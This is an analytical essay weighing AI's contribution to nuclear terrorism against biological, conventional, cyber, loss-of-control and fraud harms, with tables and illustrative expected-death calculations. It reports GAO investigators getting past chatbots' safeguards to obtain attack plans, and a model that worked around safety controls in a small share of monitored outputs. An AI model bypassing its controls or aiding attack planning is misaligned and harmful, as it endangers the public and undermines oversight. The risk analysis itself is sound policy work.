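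An appendix to the Risk Report lists Anthropic's criteria for choosing which dangers to focus on. The company looks for a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood, and for a clear role for AI beyond what other technologies already make possible. It gives less weight to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It also favours prevention where a threat would give little warning.

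Nuclear terrorism ranks low on likelihood and historical precedent, since no such attack has ever happened, but it could do more damage than most chemical attacks. Yet Anthropic kept chemical weapons in its thresholds, even though it thinks that attackers would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe and that the authorities would have chances to stop them. The company evidently cares at least as much about how far knowledge would help an attacker as about how many people one attack could kill.

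Amodei puts biology first for different reasons. He says it is "by far the area I'm most worried about" because it could do so much damage and is so hard to defend against. A disease spreads by itself, whereas vaccines and treatments have to reach huge numbers of people quickly. A crude nuclear bomb could devastate a city but could not spread to the next one. These reasons would still hold if uranium were easier to get, so they support ranking biology first more strongly than the argument about materials does alone.

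He doesn't dismiss the nuclear danger, though. He writes that much of his argument about biology also applies to "cyberattacks, chemical weapons, or nuclear technology". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, still forbids Claude outright to help make nuclear weapons. Nuclear risk could also come back under the company's thresholds indirectly, because one of them covers AI that could do the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as energy and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research.

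Researchers outside the companies often concentrate on the same dangers. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine predictions about such an event. It covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, but not nuclear ones. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because the centre is part of Harvard, where Graham Allison and Bunn did much to draw attention to nuclear terrorism.

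### What would make a low ranking harder to defend?

The argument about materials would be much weaker if a terrorist group obtained nuclear material. That could happen if a state with nuclear weapons collapsed, or if someone stole part of the Iranian uranium that inspectors have been unable to check. AI's help would also be more dangerous if material were easier to get. Suppose a model raises the chance that a group with the necessary material can build a bomb from 30% to 60%, and the group has a 50% chance of delivering it. If the chance of getting material is 1%, the model adds 15 successful attacks per 10,000 attempts. If that chance rises to 10%, the model adds 150.

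A much easier way to produce fissile material would matter even more, because a group could then obtain it without getting past any guards. Several specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed feared that AI could help develop such a method, although states would probably benefit before terrorists did.

New evidence about models could also change the ranking. If a controlled trial found that newcomers with a model came much closer to a workable design than newcomers with a search engine, it would be hard to keep arguing that AI adds nothing to the science already public. Evidence that a model could teach difficult workshop skills would matter even more, because it would weaken the best remaining reason to think that a group with fissile material would fail.

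Nuclear weapons could move up the list without becoming more dangerous if biological attacks, which rank above them, became much less of a threat. To reduce that threat, Amodei wants governments to require DNA companies to screen their orders, and he wants more research on air purification and faster vaccines.

OpenAI says it will reconsider which dangers it tracks when it learns "significant new information", which would presumably include a major theft of uranium. By then it might be late to start building safeguards. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude before they gave Anthropic the list of warning signs its classifier is based on, and a group that already had the material might not need that long to build a weapon.

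## How does the risk compare with other harms from AI?

Comparing the nuclear risk with other harms from AI means weighing an unlikely catastrophe against smaller harms that are already happening. A nuclear explosion in a city could kill more people in a day than terrorists with guns and ordinary bombs kill worldwide in several years. People have already used AI to help them make explosives and break into computers, but there is no public record of anyone using it to get closer to a nuclear weapon.

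The table compares six kinds of harm on five points. The entries are rough judgements.

| Harm | Chance without AI | What AI adds | Severity | Barriers other than AI safeguards | Evidence about AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist nuclear bomb | Disputed by a factor of thousands | No large benefit for smuggling plans; unknown for building | Tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths | Very strong: the material is scarce and guarded | Weak, and partly secret |
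| Biological attack | Low for a pandemic; small attacks have happened | A lot in computer tests, little in a 2025 laboratory trial | From a few deaths to many millions | Moderate: laboratory skill, patchy checks on DNA orders | Controlled trials, but of old models |
| Bombing, shooting or vehicle attack | Certain every year | Saves planning time; effect on deaths unknown | Usually fewer than 200 deaths | Weak for guns and vehicles, stronger for bombs | Real cases, but no controlled trials |
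| Cyberattack | Certain every day | Faster, cheaper attacks | Mostly money and disruption | Moderate: good security stops most attacks | Reports of real attacks |
| Loss of control over AI | None | All of the risk | Possibly worldwide | Few, and untested | Tests and minor incidents |
| Fraud and harm to vulnerable users | Certain every day | Probably substantial for fraud; disputed for users' mental health | Small to fatal in each case, with many cases | Mixed | Individual cases and lawsuits |

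### What did Anthropic find about biological weapons?

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and, with looser safeguards, Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved users. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) that the model could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It has made no such finding about nuclear weapons, which its thresholds no longer cover.

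This judgement is partly a precaution. Anthropic also writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes this threshold. It had "conservatively" treated earlier models as passing, and it did the same with the new model because it was generally more capable.

Specialists tested a version of the model without the usual safeguards and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it offered nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered the rare insights of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The chemistry result is hard to interpret because there were so few raters and they disagreed so widely.

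The specialists also saw the model get some quantities wrong by about a factor of ten and give figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of these errors than those who didn't, so the model is less useful to the beginners described in the threshold than to experts.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach its higher threshold, which covers help with new kinds of weapons. It had concluded the same about the earlier Mythos 5, but with less confidence than for previous models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers.

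Outsiders have trouble checking such judgements. Anthropic reported that the testing organisation METR had examined the new model's ability to do AI research, but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. When the next version came out in November, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that it fell short of the higher threshold, but called these decisions "a function of vibes". He wanted Anthropic to specify what result would have crossed that threshold. He also doubted that its methods would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

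The risk depends on the safeguards as well as the model, and safeguards can fail for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' conversations lacked the bioweapon filters for eleven months. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Can a beginner with a chatbot do the laboratory work?

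By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). That summer, the research group Active Site tested whether such ability would help beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from three companies, with the safety filters off. The participants' only training was in safety and how to use a language model.

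Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is very weak evidence about AI's effect, so the researchers combined results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

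Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the group with AI thought less of the AI as the weeks went by. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for some procedures but often recommended the wrong materials for others.

AI helped much more with work at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems as beginners with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so beginners missed some of the benefit because they didn't know how to use the models. They may miss less of it with newer models, and both trials used models that are now well over a year old.

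Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that a model can put much of the necessary skill into words. They point to people who managed complex technical work without formal training, such as the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011. The laboratory trial gives some support to their argument that inexperience doesn't stop everyone, because five people finished the central tasks with neither AI nor a teacher. But if the missing skill could easily be put into words, the group with AI should have done noticeably better, and it did not.

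Even a large improvement in laboratory skill would not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely they would consider an outbreak caused by people if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance. Their answer is a guess, but as with a nuclear bomb, help with one step has a limited effect when other steps are also hard.

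### Are biological weapons really easier than nuclear ones?

The materials for a biological weapon are easier to get than those for a nuclear weapon. According to the Belfer Center, American rules on screening DNA orders do not bind every private supplier, and public health systems often notice an outbreak only after it has begun to spread.

Yet terrorists have also done badly with biological and chemical weapons, as the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the West Point military academy. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, but its nerve agent killed only 13 people. The American anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, even though the FBI concluded that the sender was a government biological weapons researcher. The Islamic State once ruled more people than live in New York City, but could produce only weak mustard gas.

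Bergen concludes that the barriers to biological weapons used to be very high, but he fears AI and new biological techniques will lower them. He cites Stanford scientists who announced in August 2026 that they had used AI to design and make 16 new viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and making them took a specialist laboratory. WDBO, an American news station, reports that Anthropic has found unnamed users seeking Claude's help with research that could have led to biological weapons. This is evidence that some people want such help, but not that any of them could have succeeded.

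Dario Amodei's point that a disease spreads by itself, unlike a nuclear explosion, applies only to some biological attacks. Anthrax, for example, doesn't spread from person to person, and an anthrax attack might kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb.

### Do ordinary bombs and guns deserve more attention?

On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven other people. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* reports that police called it the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. The soldier had served in the special forces, so it is hard to know how much he needed ChatGPT's help.

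In the same article Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst, argues that AI companies worry too much about the worst weapons and too little about the most likely ones. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and many of their attacks fail because of incompetence or poor planning, which AI could correct. Brobst compares a 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, that killed 14 people with the Islamic State's attacks in Paris that year, which killed 130. He attributes such differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. But a chatbot can't supply more attackers, and the Paris attacks involved several teams backed by an organisation, whereas a married couple carried out the San Bernardino shooting.

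Some groups have begun using AI for more than propaganda. Bergen describes a July 2026 study in which Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group. She found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. The evidence of real use is better here than for any nuclear plot, but interviews can't be used to determine how many more people Boko Haram killed because it had AI.

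In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, got plans for feasible attacks out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November. Two of the plans were for vehicle bombs meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. The staff got each plan in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing answers or suspending accounts, but the staff got around them with common techniques.

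GAO checked that the plans were viable by consulting experts, doing research and watching sites. The chatbots combined existing information within hours, a task that GAO estimates would otherwise have taken weeks or months. GAO did not report testing that estimate by having a second team plan the same attacks with only a search engine. The investigators may also have been more persistent, or better at avoiding safeguards, than most would-be attackers.

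Google and OpenAI responded that GAO had tested earlier models, while Anthropic said that determined users could get past safeguards, according to NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *AI Chatbots Generate Terror Plans, GAO Report Finds* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans hearings when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

If AI saves an attacker a few weeks, that matters more for an ordinary bomb than for a nuclear one, because an ordinary bomb doesn't require uranium. However, AI adds little to the easiest attacks. Bergen notes that a man with no training from any terrorist group shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, and that another man killed 14 with a truck in New Orleans in 2025. AI probably helps most with attacks of moderate difficulty, such as large conventional bombs, which are hard enough that attackers can fail but don't require anything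 nearly impossible to get.

### How could AI help a bomb plot escape the police?

Police foil a large share of bomb plots, so plotters might benefit as much from staying hidden as from building a better bomb, according to *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The report says future AI could raise the risk by improving plotters' technical skill and by making them harder to detect. AI might give advice on avoiding the police, or it might replace the experienced terrorists who now coach some plotters online, so that plotters don't have to contact a person who may be under surveillance.

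Suppose, with invented numbers, that police stop 60% of plots and that half of the remaining bombs work. A plot then has a 20% chance of success:

*0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2*

If AI raised the share of bombs that work from 50 to 60%, the chance would rise to 24%. It would rise by just as much if the bombs were no better but the police stopped only 52% of plots:

*0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24*

A safety test that examined only the quality of the technical advice would miss the second effect. GovAI thinks that current tests may put too little weight on detection. The same criticism applies to tests for nuclear risk, since a nuclear plot would also have to stay hidden.

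More attention to conventional attacks would have drawbacks. Brobst wants AI companies to hire specialists in terrorism and conventional weapons, work more closely with the police and tighten their filters. But far more people have innocent questions about guns, vehicles and chemicals than about weapons-grade uranium, so a broad filter would annoy hunters, farmers and novelists. Closer monitoring would also expose more private conversations to the authorities.

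### Cyberattacks

AI's effect is easiest to see in cybersecurity, where attackers have begun to use agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. By June 2026 security researchers had seen a group with suspected links to China use an agent against Asian technology firms. The agent could map its target and switch between tools without a person directing each step, though good security still stops most attacks.

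Unlike a nuclear attack, cyberattacks happen constantly and require little besides a computer, and the evidence about them comes from actual victims. Most also do far less harm. Stealing a company's customer records would cost the company money, but disabling a hospital or a power grid could kill people, though probably far fewer than a nuclear bomb would.

Such cases don't establish how much damage AI has added, because some of the attackers would have tried anyway with older tools. But defenders can study each attack and prepare for the next one. With nuclear terrorism, there might be no clear evidence that AI had made a difference until a bomb exploded.

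### Loss of control and everyday harms

Some researchers worry most about AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, perhaps in ways people can't reverse. This risk comes entirely from AI, and governments have no equivalent of fissile material to guard to prevent it.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its own models' misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", having become less certain after its models behaved badly in cybersecurity tests. It also found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The model seemed to be trying to finish its users' tasks rather than pursue aims of its own. This is evidence that control can fail in small ways, but using it to estimate the chance of a worldwide disaster takes at least as much guesswork as estimating the chance of nuclear terrorism.

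Each case of AI-enabled fraud or harm to a vulnerable user does far less damage than the destruction of a city, but more than a billion people use AI, so even a rare harm can affect many of them. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. Parents have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which offers AI companions, over the deaths of teenagers who used their chatbots, though it is hard to prove what a chatbot contributed to a suicide.

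### How many deaths might AI add?

One way to compare such different dangers is to estimate the deaths that AI adds in an average year:

*extra deaths a year = deaths per attack × yearly chance of an attack without AI × proportional increase due to AI*

Suppose that a nuclear attack would kill 100,000 people and that AI makes one 10% more likely. Both numbers are illustrative. With the 3.4% yearly risk from Matthew Bunn's example, the result is:

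*100,000 × 0.034 × 0.1 = 340*

Someone closer to John Mueller's scepticism might put the yearly risk at 0.001%, which is still higher than his own odds imply. Then:

*100,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.1*

That is one death every ten years. The two people agree about the bomb and about AI, but their answers differ by a factor of 3,400 because they disagree about how likely nuclear terrorism would be without AI.

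The next table compares these results with invented figures for two other dangers. One is a pandemic, which is assumed to kill 10 million people and to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year without AI. The middle nuclear row uses a probability of 0.1% a year, roughly David Albright's upper limit.

| Danger | Expected deaths a year without AI | Increase due to AI | Extra deaths a year |
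|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Nuclear attack, 3.4% a year | 3,400 | 10% | 340 |
| Conventional terrorism | 7,000 | 1% | 70 |
| Nuclear attack, 0.1% a year | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Nuclear attack, 0.001% a year | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |

On these numbers, AI's contribution to nuclear terrorism matters more than its contribution to conventional terrorism if the baseline risk of a nuclear terrorist attack is above 0.7% a year, or about 7% a decade. Estimates from well-informed people fall on both sides of that threshold. The median answer in Senator Lugar's survey was 20% a decade, though that included attacks by governments, and Albright's estimate was below 1%.

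The ranking at the top is no more certain. If the chance of the pandemic were one in 100,000 a year, AI would add 50 deaths through it instead of 500, and the nuclear danger would rank first for anyone who accepted Bunn's example. Trials have measured how much AI helps beginners with biology, but they can't measure how often someone would try to start a pandemic.

AI's effect also need not be 10% at every baseline. If the sceptic's 0.001% a year reflects how hard it is to build a bomb, a very capable model might make an attack twenty times as likely. AI would then add 19 deaths a year, nearly 200 times as many as a 10% increase would add, but still fewer than the 70 from conventional terrorism.

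### What do expected deaths leave out?

Although the average is 340 deaths a year, AI would add no nuclear deaths in most decades and then 100,000 or more in one day. Survivors would have injuries and radiation sickness, and part of the city might be uninhabitable.

The response to a terrorist nuclear attack could kill more people than the attack itself. Bergen recalls that after 2001 the fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped persuade the United States to invade Iraq, which turned out to have no such weapons. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American troops. If a government lost a city and blamed a nuclear-armed state, rightly or wrongly, it might start a far worse war. Panic could do further damage, as people fled other cities and governments closed borders or suspended civil liberties.

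These effects are probably a reason to rank the nuclear risk higher, because an online theft or a roadside bomb rarely changes world politics. But a pandemic would also have these effects, and even a failed or imaginary nuclear plot could cause some of them.

People also disagree about the moral weight of the deaths. In an expected-value calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 deaths is as bad as 100 certain deaths. Some people would work harder to prevent the larger disaster, because a society may never recover from one that is large enough. Others would put the 100 first, because those deaths are certain and the larger disaster probably won't happen. More data about AI would not resolve this disagreement. Counting deaths also leaves out most of the harm from fraud and cyberattacks, whose victims mainly lose money, privacy or services they depend on.

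### The largest risk or the best use of effort?

Where to spend the next million dollars depends on how much the money would reduce each risk. That may have little to do with how large the risk is, so even a perfect ranking of risks by size would not be enough to decide.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI adds 340 deaths a year through nuclear terrorism and 70 through conventional terrorism. A new safety team could cut the first figure by 0.1%, because companies already train their models to refuse nuclear requests and governments already guard the material. Or it could cut the second by 5%, because few people have worked on it:

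*340 × 0.001 = 0.34 deaths prevented a year*

*70 × 0.05 = 3.5 deaths prevented a year*

The smaller risk would be the better choice for extra effort by a factor of ten. This is the most persuasive version of Brobst's case because it doesn't assume that ordinary bombs are worse than nuclear ones. It does require evidence that the extra effort would work, but GAO's investigators got past the existing safeguards. The calculation would also change if someone found a cheap way to close a serious gap in nuclear safeguards.

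The best way to reduce these risks differs for governments and AI companies. With Bunn's baseline, nuclear terrorism would cause 3,400 expected deaths a year without AI, and AI would add 340, for a total of 3,740. A government that cut the whole risk by 1% by making bomb material harder to steal would prevent about 37 deaths a year, while an AI company that cut only AI's contribution by 1% would prevent about three. Governments should therefore usually start by securing uranium, but AI companies have none to secure and can only make their models safer. In biology, governments have an obvious gap to close in the screening of DNA orders.

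Effort can also go into measuring a risk, for example by repeating the Nth Country Experiment with a language model. If the model helped a lot, governments and companies could strengthen their safeguards before anyone exploited it, and if it helped very little, they could move specialists to other work. Another trial of beginners in a biology laboratory might change fewer decisions, because Anthropic already applies strict biological safeguards to its best models without waiting for proof that they are dangerous.
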